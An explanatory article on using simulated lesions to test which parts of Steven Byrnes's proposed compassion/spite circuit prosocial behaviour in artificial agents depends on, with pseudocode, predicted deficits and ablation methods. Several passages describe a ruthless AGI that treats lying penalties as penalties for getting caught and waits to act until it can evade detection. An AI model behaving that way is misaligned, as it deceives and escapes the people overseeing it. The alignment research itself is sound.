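# Finding which parts of a social-instinct circuit prosocial behaviour depends on, by simulated lesions

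## Social instincts, brain-like AGI and the idea of a simulated lesion

Social instincts are the inborn reactions and drives from which compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness develop. Some AI safety researchers hope to build similar drives into a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, so that it would care what happens to people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has proposed a circuit of connected signals that might produce such drives in the human brain. Nobody yet knows which of those signals kind behaviour depends on. One way to find out is to build small artificial agents that contain the circuit, remove its parts one at a time and in combination, and measure how the agents then treat one another. Each removal is a simulated lesion, which machine-learning researchers usually call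 an ablation.

### The two subsystems

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI whose learning and motivation would run on algorithms similar to those of the human brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) summarises his account of the brain, which divides it into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem comprises the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts life with random settings, so it produces nothing useful until it learns within the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds specific routines set by the genome. It runs some reflexes itself and sends the Learning Subsystem the reward signals that shape what the animal learns to do.

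An essay in the magazine Asterisk compares the arrangement to a learner and a teacher inside one brain. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

The arrangement raises a difficulty for social behaviour. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark stings, and on his view the sting comes from an inborn circuit. But "Rita", "politics" and the grammar of the remark are patterns that the cortex learned over the years, and the genome cannot specify beforehand which neurons will hold them. Any social-instinct circuit therefore needs some way to link learned concepts to inborn reactions. In Byrnes's solution, predictors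 learn to trigger the reaction from the concepts. An experimenter can remove this linking machinery too.

### Reward, innate drive and desire

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes between reward, innate drives and desires, which overlap in everyday speech. Lesion results are hard to interpret without these distinctions. Reward is a signal inside the brain, so cheese is not a reward, although eating it causes reward signals in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a built-in circuit that produces such signals, positive or negative (negative reward is punishment). A desire is learned when a concept that was active just before a reward comes to seem good as an end in itself. People desire world peace, or a nap, though no gene codes for either. In a brain that never stops learning, a desire soon disappears if it stops predicting reward.

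An experimenter can delete a drive much more cleanly than a desire, because the drive is a designed component with a known place in the agent, while the desire forms somewhere inside a learned network and its location may differ between agents. If the drive is absent from the start, the corresponding desire should never form. If the experimenter removes the drive from an adult agent, the desire may survive for a while and then fade, so an experimenter who stops measuring too early could wrongly conclude that the drive did not matter.

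Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for reward from believing that a friend or admired person feels good, and punishment from believing that they feel bad. Approval Reward is reward from believing that such a person feels good about oneself or one's actions. Each term describes a group of situations that trigger reward. Byrnes traces both to the same circuit, so neither refers to a component that an experimenter could simply disable.

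### Why caring would have to come from the reward function

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be indifferent to people unless its designers prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that a system that can found companies or invent new sciences is not choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic. One is that the system imitates humans, which he thinks explains nearly all the abilities of today's large language models and why they are not ruthless by default. The other is that the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring the preferred future about.

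A brain-like AGI would rely on planning and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, to search for whatever means advance its objective. If the objective is for a human to be happy, forcibly drugging the human is a candidate plan. A penalty for lying becomes, in effect, a penalty for getting caught. If the reward function omits concern for people, the search will not add it. Byrnes illustrates this elsewhere with MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not start pursuing justice.

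Humans also learn by reinforcement and plan, but most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes the difference to social instincts. He does not think intelligence requires these instincts, and cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about honour and justice without any motivation to act on the answers.

Parts of this are open to dispute. Readers of the essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a system that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learned to go beyond them. That objection matters most for language models, but Beren Millidge's "Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models" (2023) bears directly on brain-like agents. Millidge argues that an agent that has learned to predict its own rewards will feel others' emotions as its own,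 so this capacity did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Someone else's injury resembles the agent's own, so the learned prediction carries over to it.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that being injured and seeing another injured are less alike than they seem, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. His account of desire also implies that a learner that keeps updating will find that another's injury causes it no pain, so the reaction it carried over from its own injuries will fade.

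The disagreement is partly empirical, and experiments on small agents can help with it. An experimenter can remove the entire circuit and see whether any concern for others remains after long training. If some does, Millidge is right about at least that kind of agent, and every later lesion result has to be compared with a baseline above zero.

### The case for starting from human instincts

A programmer can put anything into a reinforcement learner's reward function, but Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that nobody knows what to put there to produce good motives. The one working example is the human reward function, which leads to compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms sometimes but not reliably, so it seems worth learning how it does so.

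He would leave some human drives out of the copy, such as those that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. An AGI would also grow up without a human body, outside a human culture and at a different speed, so the same drives could lead to different conduct. These differences weaken the most reassuring argument for safety, which is that people with these instincts mostly turn out tolerably well. That leaves the harder task of working out which innate component, combined with which experience, produces which motive.

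Lesion experiments supply part of that understanding and can also reveal the side effects of removing a trait. For example, Byrnes thinks it plausible that the sense of fairness develops from the same innate reactions as jealousy. If so, an engineer who removed jealousy from an AGI might also remove its concern for fairness. Researchers could use a simulated agent with both traits to test whether they depend on a shared part of the circuit before anyone made that change to a powerful system.

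### What a simulated lesion is

A simulated lesion is the deliberate removal, silencing or fixing of one part of an artificial agent to see what changes. The term comes from neurology, where researchers compare the abilities patients have lost with the locations of their brain damage. This method has taught neurologists a great deal, but they can't choose where the damage occurs. Damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels, so it may destroy half of one functional area and a third of the next. Injuries also differ between patients, and no patient has an undamaged twin with the same life history to serve as a comparison.

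Software removes most of these obstacles. An experimenter can delete a single signal and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. An intact copy with the same starting weights, surroundings and sequence of random numbers can serve as the control. The experimenter can repeat the comparison from many random starts to learn whether the effect is dependable or an accident of one run.

The largest advantage of simulated lesions is that they can be tested in every combination. A circuit with *n* removable parts has 2ⁿ versions, from the intact circuit to the empty one. Eight parts give 256 versions, and repeating each twenty times takes 5,120 runs. That is manageable for a small agent, but no hospital could assemble a group of patients with the corresponding lesions.

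Simulated lesions are meant to find the load-bearing parts of the circuit. A part is load-bearing for a property if removing it, alone or together with other parts, destroys that property. When other parts are removed too, the part counts only if the property would survive the removal of those other parts alone. Without this condition, every part would be load-bearing, because deleting the whole circuit destroys everything. Two parts that back each other up are both load-bearing, because the property survives the loss of either one but not of both.

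The property also has to be named each time, because a part can be load-bearing for one property and irrelevant to another. Consider a home carer who visits an elderly man every morning, cooks his breakfast and has grown fond of him. If her fondness vanished overnight and nothing else changed, she would still come and cook, because the agency pays her and checks her visits. Her caring about him depends on her fondness, but the breakfasts don't. An observer who counted only breakfasts would conclude that her fondness did nothing, until the agency stopped checking her visits and the difference showed.

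Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever its motive. A caring agent values another's welfare as an end in itself, while a strategic cooperator helps others only because helping serves its other ends. Both can show the same prosocial behaviour as long as helping serves the strategic cooperator's other ends, so a lesion that turns a caring agent into a strategic cooperator may not change the number of helpful acts.

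In a powerful system, this could be the most dangerous result. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a ruthless AGI held back only by the risk of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

Caring does not guarantee help, either. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that the distress people feel at a friend's suffering can lead them to look away. Whether helping falls or stays steady is therefore only weak evidence of whether caring remains.

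### How far the evidence reaches

Byrnes describes the circuit's neuron groups as hypothesised, and the magazine Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Asterisk cites two findings in mice that support the general picture. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits through which isolation drives an animal to seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech found a circuit, involving other hypothalamic neurons, that gates mating. These results make it credible that small groups of cells in the Steering Subsystem can control social behaviour, but they do not show that any such group produces compassion.

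*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), a simulation study, cites a 2009 article in *Brain* on people with damage to one of two frontal areas. According to its title, the article found a double dissociation between emotional empathy (sharing a feeling) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels). That is, damage to one area impairs emotional empathy but spares cognitive empathy, and damage to the other does the reverse, so the two appear to be separable in humans. However, both areas are in the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, so we can infer little from this finding about the innate circuit beneath.

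Artificial agents have so far been much simpler than the proposal. *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”* (2022) announces a small group's plan to show, among other things, that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour in simulation. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) traces a help circuit through the connection weights of a very small network. Weights indicate which units could influence an action, but establishing that the action depends on those units requires removing them.

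No published lesion study of a complete candidate social-instinct circuit has turned up, although one may exist. The closest match is *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026), in which helping stopped after a lesion to the one channel that coupled a partner's bodily need to the agent's own. This fits the finding in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) that prosocial behaviour arose only with such coupling. A single channel is much simpler than a circuit whose parts may compensate for each other, and most of the method has yet to be tried on such a circuit, where it is needed.

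The experimenter first lists the parts of the candidate circuit that can be removed, then decides how and when in the agent's life to remove each one, and measures what changes compared with intact copies. The next step is to remove parts in combination, because single removals miss parts that back each other up. If the agent still helps after a lesion, the experimenter must test separately whether it still cares or now cooperates for its own advantage. Only after these steps can designers use the results to decide which parts of a more capable system should have backups and which parts to monitor.

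## Listing the removable parts of a candidate circuit

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that makes the happiness of people we like feel good to us and their suffering feel bad, and does the reverse for people we hate. He presents it in prose and diagrams, but describes its signals precisely enough to program. Before removing a signal, an experimenter has to know what it does and what should go wrong without it.

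### Noticing another person

The circuit starts with innate detectors for conspecifics, meaning other members of the same species. Byrnes infers that nearly all animals have such detectors, because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or herd. In humans the detectors would respond to faces, gait and voices, and he thinks one of them responds to eye contact. The detectors pick up simple patterns of shape and movement, so they make mistakes. An innate spider detector can fire at a centipede and miss a spider that sits still, and a face detector will also have false alarms.

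All these detectors switch on the same signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes guesses that a small group of cells in the hypothalamus produces it, but nobody has found them. He suggests that neuroscientists locate the face detector, trace where its output goes, and study each destination in turn.

Detectors respond only to someone who is present, but people also worry about friends in other cities. Byrnes explains this with a short-term predictor, a supervised learner with three connections. Its context is the learned concepts active at the moment, its supervisor is the innate signal it learns to predict, and its output can trigger that same signal. After enough meetings with a friend, just thinking of her switches on the flag.

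*Social drives 1* uses spiders to explain why the predictor has to act before the reward is computed. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one you merely know to be nearby. If only the sight of the spider caused punishment, the brain would soon learn that an unseen spider is harmless, and closing your eyes would bring relief. If a predictor can also trigger the innate reaction, the punishment continues while the spider is hidden, so the brain keeps treating the hidden spider as bad. By the same reasoning, concern for an absent friend lasts only if thinking about her continues to produce real reward and punishment.

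Such a predictor also learns things nobody intended. A reader asked Byrnes whether a spider on an exercise bike would make people afraid of exercise bikes. He replied that it would, very slightly, and that the effect would probably disappear after a few harmless bikes. A simulated agent might respond faintly to a friend's coat or to the room where they usually meet, so an experimenter who tests its concern for an absent friend should also test its response to her belongings.

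### Reading another's feelings

The Steering Subsystem has signals for the agent's own pleasure and pain but no direct access to anyone else's, so knowing that someone is there is not enough to determine how they feel. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by training a predictor on the agent's own feelings and then, for a fraction of a second, using it on another person.

He illustrates the process with a smile. The agent first forms concepts of its own feelings, such as pleasure, from its own bodily signals. It also notices that it smiles when pleased, so the concepts of smiling and pleasure become associated. Meanwhile, a short-term predictor learns that the pleasure concept goes with the innate pleasure signal. When another person appears, the flag briefly draws attention away from the agent's own body, so the feeling concepts can reflect the rest of the thought, which is about the other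 person, who is smiling. The smile weakly activates the pleasure concept, and the predictor responds as if to the agent's own pleasure.

This works only if the predictor's learning rate (how much each experience changes it) is above zero only while the agent attends to its own body. If the predictor also learned while the agent was attending to someone else, it would register an error each time, because the agent itself would not be feeling the predicted pleasure. It would gradually stop responding to other people's smiles.

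The last step is a gate. If the flag is on and the predictor indicates pleasure or displeasure, the Steering Subsystem registers that a conspecific seems to be feeling it. If the flag is off, the same output concerns the agent itself, and the gate stays shut.

Byrnes thinks the brain has at least two predictors for some innate signals, so an experimenter has to be careful about which one to remove. For example, if an employee has a bullying boss, one predictor uses sights and sounds, and makes the employee tense when the boss approaches. Another uses feeling concepts and responds when the boss herself seems tense. Only the second belongs to the part of the circuit that detects other people's feelings.

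The circuit can respond directly only to another person's feelings, not to what that person sees or believes, because the Steering Subsystem has no signals for sights or beliefs. If a friend is looking at a saxophone, for example, nothing in the hypothalamus represents the saxophone. An agent without the circuit should therefore still be able to work out what its partner can see and what the partner will do next.

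One reader doubted that "I'm happy" and "she's happy" have enough in common for the circuit to work. Byrnes compares them to "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", which are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling. That is plausible for human adults, who use the same word in both cases, but a small artificial network may never form a shared concept. If it represents its own pleasure and its partner's in unrelated units, the intact circuit will do nothing and lesions will have no effect. The experimenter should check for this overlap before removing anything.

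### Sign, size and the whole circuit

Byrnes proposes a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter that determines whether another's feelings are rewarding or punishing. When it is positive, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. A negative value reverses both effects, which produces spite and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune). Other innate circuits would set the parameter, but he leaves most of them unspecified. One candidate shifts a person towards "friend" if good things tend to happen around them, such as the agent getting a meal when hungry.

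Phasic arousal, a jump in bodily alertness that lasts a fraction of a second, sets the size of the reward. It happens, for instance, when someone recognises a face, and it reflects how much the encounter seems to matter. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake. This arousal is the agent's own, separate from any arousal it attributes to the other person.

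The whole circuit fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
at every moment:

    flag = any_detector(senses) or presence_predictor(thought)
    train(presence_predictor, target = flag)

    watching_own_body = attention_is_inward(thought) and not flag

    if watching_own_body:
        feeling_concepts = read(own_body)
    else:
        feeling_concepts = infer_from(thought)

    guess = feeling_predictor(feeling_concepts)    # -1 misery, +1 delight
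    if watching_own_body:
        train(feeling_predictor, target = own_feeling)

    other_feels = guess if flag else 0
    reward = reward + sign * size * other_feels
```

Suppose a friend seems miserable (`other_feels` is −0.8) and the encounter matters moderately (`size` is 0.5). With `sign` at +1, the agent receives a reward of −0.4, a mild punishment. If the miserable person is an enemy and `sign` is −1, the agent receives +0.4, a mild reward for seeing that person miserable.

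The numbers and the multiplication are one reading of Byrnes's diagrams, which show the direction of each effect but give no values. He also thinks the product fails at the extremes, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. The line that trains the presence predictor is also simplified. As written, the predictor can keep reinforcing its own false alarms indefinitely, so in a working version the innate detectors must sometimes override it.

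### What each removal should do

The table below lists each part and the deficit expected from removing it. "Byrnes" in the last column means Byrnes describes the effect himself, though usually as ordinary human variation rather than the result of a lesion. "Derived" means the prediction follows from the pseudocode. All the predictions assume the part is missing from the start of the agent's life.

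| Part | Removal in code | Predicted deficit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innate detectors | `any_detector` always returns off | The flag never comes on and the presence predictor has nothing to learn from, so the agent is indifferent to everyone | Derived |
| Eye-contact detector alone | That detector returns off | Concern for others survives, but the wish to be liked weakens | Derived |
| Flag | `flag = off` | Indifference to people, although the agent can still recognise them and predict their actions | Byrnes for the indifference; the rest derived |
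| Presence predictor | Its output is always off | Concern stops when the person is out of sight | Byrnes for spiders; derived for people |
| Attention switch | `feeling_concepts` always reads the agent's own body | The agent mistakes its own mood for other people's, and when contented it overlooks a friend's distress | Derived |
| Learning-rate switch | `feeling_predictor` trains at every moment | Concern appears early and then fades | Byrnes |
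| Feeling predictor | `guess = 0` | No response to anyone's feelings, and perhaps poorer planning around the agent's own future feelings | Derived |
| "Conspecific seems to be feeling" signal | `other_feels = 0` | No response to anyone's feelings, with planning intact | Derived |
| Friend/enemy parameter, fixed | `sign = +1` | Spite disappears, and the agent sympathises even with those who attack it | Derived |
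| Friend/enemy parameter, silenced | `sign = 0` | Neither compassion nor spite | Derived |
| Phasic arousal | `size` has one constant value | A stranger's feelings count as much as those of someone important to the agent | Derived |

The two rows on the friend/enemy parameter describe different experiments on the same line of code. Compassion survives if the experimenter fixes the parameter at "friend" but vanishes if it is set to zero, so the second experiment alone could wrongly suggest that compassion needs the capacity for spite. The report of any lesion therefore has to include the value that replaced the missing signal.

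The feeling predictor and the signal behind the gate are also easy to confuse, because removing either one stops the agent from responding to other people's feelings. But Byrnes thinks the predictor also helps with planning, because it gives the Steering Subsystem a prediction of how a possible plan would feel. An agent that loses the predictor might therefore stop helping because it plans badly. Silencing the gated signal avoids this problem because it leaves the predictor in place.

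Byrnes suspects that arousal magnifies good and bad feelings of every kind. If so, an agent without arousal would have weaker motives for everything, including eating. To learn what arousal contributes to social behaviour, the experimenter should leave it in place and cut only its connection to this circuit.

If the detectors count as one part and the friend/enemy parameter is always fixed at "friend", the circuit has nine parts, each present or removed, which gives 512 versions. Social reward requires all four of the detectors, the flag, the feeling predictor and the gated signal, so the 480 versions that lack at least one of these should behave identically, and only the other 32 can differ. A few of the 480 are still worth running, because an agent that keeps helping without social reward must have some other reason to help.

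Byrnes's remarks on rodents suggest that an agent could behave prosocially without the full circuit. He cites experiments in which rats choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, or free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it. These rats might have the full circuit, or perhaps contented rats squeak in a certain way that other rats find rewarding in itself. An agent built with that shortcut would help without inferring its partner's feelings. It would also help less if the partner fell silent, whereas an agent with the full circuit could still infer the partner's feelings from the situation.

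Some parts also serve other drives. Byrnes sketches a "drive to feel feared", which would make it rewarding to see another person seem frightened or submissive, and so lead people to seek dominance. This drive uses the same flag and arousal as compassion but takes a different feeling as its input. Removing the flag would abolish both, so an engineer who wanted to remove only the drive to feel feared would have to silence the signal for another person's fear.

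### How certain the parts are

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of the circuit. He calls the general division of the brain, the innate detectors, the flag and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rate, and about the brief reading of another's feelings. He considers the compassion / spite circuit itself, which adds the friend/enemy parameter and the arousal multiplier, much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

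These are one author's judgements of his own theory, but they help an experimenter decide what to vary. The parts that convert another's feelings into reward are the least certain, so it makes sense to build several versions of them and check whether a lesion has the same effect in each. For example, a result that depends on multiplying by arousal may reflect a guess about one line of code.

Byrnes revised the online text twice in the spring of 2026, and version 3 of the preprint followed on 27 May. The revised text keeps the statement of confidence word for word but changes the list of parts in three ways.

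In April he renamed the flag the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex. The new name describes a fast, involuntary event, whereas the old one suggested a variable that stays on for as long as someone is in mind. This event changes attention and can also change other innate signals, such as pleasure and arousal. If that is right, deleting the flag removes more than one bit of information, and the pseudocode above understates the damage.

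In May he named the feeling predictor the "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own bodily state). He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool for finding where a neural network represents a concept. He also attached the gate directly to it, so the same arrangement can now detect someone else's anger or pain as well as their pleasure.

In the third change, Byrnes dropped a second learning-rate switch, which in the 2025 text controlled learning in the cortex's model of the world. He considered it misleading and off topic, and he admitted that his main example of the remaining switch had been partly wrong. An experimenter working from the older text might waste time removing a part that Byrnes no longer proposes.

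### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the agent regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about the agent.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to think well of one |
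| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

The pseudocode has a variable for the rows but none for the columns, so the circuit doesn't register whether the other person is thinking about the agent. The right-hand column exists because the circuit tends to fire when they are. Its detectors respond strongly when someone turns to face the agent, makes eye contact or calls out to get its attention. If the person seems pleased at that moment, they are probably pleased with the agent. The agent learns to want whatever reliably precedes reward, which in this case is being liked.

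An experimenter can therefore remove both rewards that involve enemies by fixing `sign` at "friend", but no deletion will remove Approval Reward without also damaging Sympathy Reward.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows what every agent is attending to, so a substitute is to add a filter that withholds reward whenever the partner is attending to the agent. This would show what Approval Reward contributes to behaviour. But the filter is an addition to the circuit, and nothing in Byrnes's proposal corresponds to it. If an agent behaved better with the filter, a designer could not get the same improvement by removing a part.

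Byrnes uses shifts in the balance between the two rewards to explain why some people seem to care a great deal about being admired and much less about others' welfare. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to a figure at the edge of her vision or a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she develops a strong desire to be liked and comparatively little compassion. He suggests that the opposite happens in many autistic people, who respond readily to people in the background but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it, and so come to care more about others' welfare than about being admired. He offers both accounts tentatively, and has not checked a related guess that people with low arousal care more about status than about compassion.

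Raising the threshold on the detectors for distant voices and figures should favour Approval Reward, as should strengthening the burst of arousal at eye contact. Removing the eye-contact detector should favour Sympathy Reward, as should giving the agent many chances to watch others who are busy with something else.

The agent's surroundings can therefore shift the balance without a lesion. Suppose the circuit produces a hundred pulses of reward in a simulated day, and the partner is looking at the agent during ninety of them. The agent will mostly learn to seek approval. Many simple simulations put two agents in a small room where they constantly interact. If agents with this circuit became flatterers in such a room, an experimenter might wrongly attribute the flattery to the circuit.

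Arousal also affects whose approval matters. Byrnes used to think that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel, so a compliment from a boss we only mildly like can still delight us. With `size` held constant, a compliment from a passing stranger should be as rewarding as one from the boss.

The balance matters because each reward can restrain the other. Sympathy Reward alone gives some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, since it depends only on whether they feel better. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward discourages this and usually outweighs that motive. Approval Reward on its own encourages people to take credit and hide mistakes. A lesion to a shared part weakens both rewards, so it may leave their balance much the same, while a small change to one detector could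 disturb it.

Byrnes stresses that the brain could have used two, three or seven circuits instead of one. An experimenter could build a second agent with separate circuits for sympathy and approval and apply the same lesions to both agents. In the two-circuit agent, some lesions should abolish the wish to be liked without affecting compassion.

### Whether empathy needs a circuit at all

All these predictions assume that concern for others depends on the innate circuit. Millidge disputes this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, where he expects learned predictions of reward to carry over from oneself to others. This requires the brain to use the same concepts for both, which he thinks it will do because separate sets would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience.

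Millidge's account predicts that empathy should vary by degrees and increase with the similarity between the two parties. Empathy may also grow as models become larger, although Millidge allows that a larger model might draw finer distinctions between self and other. As evidence, he notes that empathy seems widespread among animals. Rats that watch another rat receive shocks become more sensitive to pain, and rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks a companion. These findings are also compatible with Byrnes's view, since rats have a hypothalamus.

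Byrnes objects that further learning would correct the carried-over predictions. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he argues that the motivation would then disappear, but he accepts that the concepts would still overlap, so that thinking about another person's happiness would always involve some of the same neurons as being happy.

He adds in the discussion below that essay that people are good at judging which analogies matter. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu has reason to expect the same from feta, but someone who eats tofu only for its taste does not. Being punched is bad because it hurts, so a sociopath who watches someone else being punched can notice the resemblance and remember that this punch won't hurt him.

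The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Millidge replied that this kind of correction "actually happens a lot", and that people lose empathy with age and experience. Where empathy survives, he thought, the brain might pass the signal to another region, which would check whether the person was a friend or an enemy and return real reward or punishment accordingly. This mechanism is very nearly the compassion / spite circuit. He also agreed with other readers that the effect would probably disappear under strong optimisation. Byrnes's account depends on the overlap between concepts, because his feeling predictor would have no signal to use without it.

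The original claims still lead to opposite predictions about an agent without the innate circuit. If empathy arises by default, such an agent should still show some concern for others, and more for partners that resemble it. Millidge believes that evolution has often reduced our natural empathy, for example towards rivals, so removing the circuit might even make an agent kinder to its enemies. Byrnes predicts a short period of concern early in life, followed by indifference to both friends and enemies.

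Both men expect some concern at the start, so a short experiment cannot decide between them. The agent has to train until its reward predictions stop changing, and it must keep learning during testing. If the experimenter freezes the reward model early, the initial confusion between self and other will last indefinitely, and Millidge will appear to be right for a trivial reason. Given what he has conceded, the most useful result may be a measurement of how long the concern lasts and how that depends on the agent's size and its similarity to its partner.

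The experimenter also has to prevent a third possibility, that an agent learns to value others' welfare without a special circuit. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that in a very social species, the welfare of others often predicts one's own. For example, a child could learn to value a parent's welfare because a well-fed parent brings food. Byrnes doubts that such a lesson would outlast childhood. He notes that he was forbidden to drive as a boy but started without a second thought once he was old enough.

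Human evidence suggests that learned concern may be more durable than that. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in *Psychological Science*, proposes that people can learn to associate another person's happiness with their own reward, and reports four online experiments testing this with 1,500 American adults. According to USC Dornsife, whose psychologists did the research, participants came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to their own gain. The effect was subtle but persisted when no rewards were involved.

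Byrnes's circuit can explain this, even though he expects a desire to fade once it stops predicting reward. All the participants had ordinary human social instincts. If good things happen around a person, the friend/enemy parameter moves towards "friend", and from then on that person's happiness produces real reward through the circuit, with or without money.

Simulations could distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could take two groups of agents, one with the circuit and one without, reward them whenever a partner is happy, and then stop the rewards. Byrnes's account predicts that concern will outlast the rewards only in the group with the circuit. Holding the friend/enemy parameter constant in a third group would show whether the change in that parameter made the concern last.

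## Choosing how and when to remove a part

The deficits predicted for the compassion / spite circuit assume that a part is missing from the start and, in most cases, that a zero or "off" replaces its signal. An experimenter could instead remove the part later or replace its signal with something else, and these choices can determine whether the part looks essential or useless.

### What to put in place of the signal

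When an experimenter removes a signal from a running program, the code that reads it still needs a number in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual substitutes in machine learning. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the signal's average, and resample ablation uses the value the signal took in another situation picked at random. Some researchers instead add random noise to the true value. For a reward circuit, an experimenter might also fix the signal at a value chosen for its meaning, or weaken it by degrees.

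Li and Janson point out that a substitute can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later steps need, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The later steps may then respond as if the situation were different, or produce nonsense because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

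Setting the friend/enemy parameter to zero makes the agent treat everyone, including its closest friend, as a stranger, because zero is the value for someone who is neither friend nor enemy. The parameter is still part of the agent and can still affect other behaviour. If another routine reads the same signal and keeps the agent away from strangers, the agent will avoid its friends too, and the experimenter may mistake some of that avoidance for a loss of compassion.

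No other number is neutral either. This circuit multiplies rather than adds, so a value of one would leave the result unchanged, but in this parameter one means "friend".

The table below shows an example. Friends (+1) make up 70% of the agent's encounters, strangers (0) 20% and enemies (−1) 10%, so the parameter averages +0.6. The other person is miserable (−0.8) and the encounter matters moderately (0.5).

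| Substitute for the parameter | Reward when a friend is miserable | Reward when an enemy is miserable |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact agent) | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average (+0.6) | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Value from another encounter | −0.24 on average, but anything from −0.40 to +0.40 | The same |
| True value plus noise | −0.40 on average | +0.40 on average |
| Fixed at "friend" (+1) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
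| True value halved | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Only setting the signal to zero abolishes compassion. When the signal is replaced with its average (mean ablation), the agent keeps 60% of its compassion for friends and extends the same amount to enemies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (small components of a language model) in reasoning models, gives the general reason. Zeroing removes both a signal's average level and its variation around that level, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation therefore tests whether compassion requires the agent to tell friends from enemies, and zeroing tests whether it requires any push towards friendliness at all.

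Resampling has the advantage of using only values the part really produces, but in this example it would make the agent enjoy its friend's misery in one encounter in ten. A slow learner would average this out and end up much like the agent with the constant +0.6, but a fast learner might alternate between kindness and cruelty.

Adding noise to a reward signal is a poor way to remove it. Li and Janson class this as a partial ablation, because the signal still carries the true value. An agent that learns from many encounters will average the noise away, and might learn to care almost normally. Noise is better for testing how much disturbance a part can tolerate.

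Weakening a signal by degrees shows how much of it the behaviour needs. Suppose the effort of helping counts as −0.1 for the agent, and helping relieves the whole −0.4 of discomfort it feels at a friend's misery. Helping then leaves the agent better off as long as more than a quarter of the signal remains. Halving the signal would not change how often the agent helps, but removing it would stop the helping. Testing several strengths between half and zero would locate the threshold.

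### How much the substitute matters

Li and Janson measured the side effects of each substitute in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least harm, a method they call optimal ablation. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as a resampled value. All four methods remove everything the component conveyed about the sentence, so Li and Janson attribute the extra harm to spoofing, which would account for most of the damage from zeroing.

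Optimal ablation, which replaces a parameter with the constant that best preserves the agent's behaviour, could mislead an experimenter studying a social circuit. If the agent lives mostly among friends, that constant is probably close to "friend", and the agent will go on helping. This would show that helping does not need the parameter to vary, but the experimenter could easily conclude that the agent does not need the parameter at all.

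No simple substitute is best everywhere. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) scored substitutes for missing parts of an image. The score rises when old interactions between inputs survive or new ones appear, so lower is better. On handwritten digits, zero scored 1.17 and the average scored 0.30. On small colour photographs, zero did better, scoring 0.66 against 0.80 for the average.

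Ren and colleagues also work through an example in which two inputs multiply, as the signals do in this circuit. They score each input by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Both inputs contribute equally to an output of *w*, so each should score *w*/2, but badly chosen substitutes give one of them −*w* and the other zero. Such substitutes would cause similar errors in any later ranking of the circuit's parts by this method.

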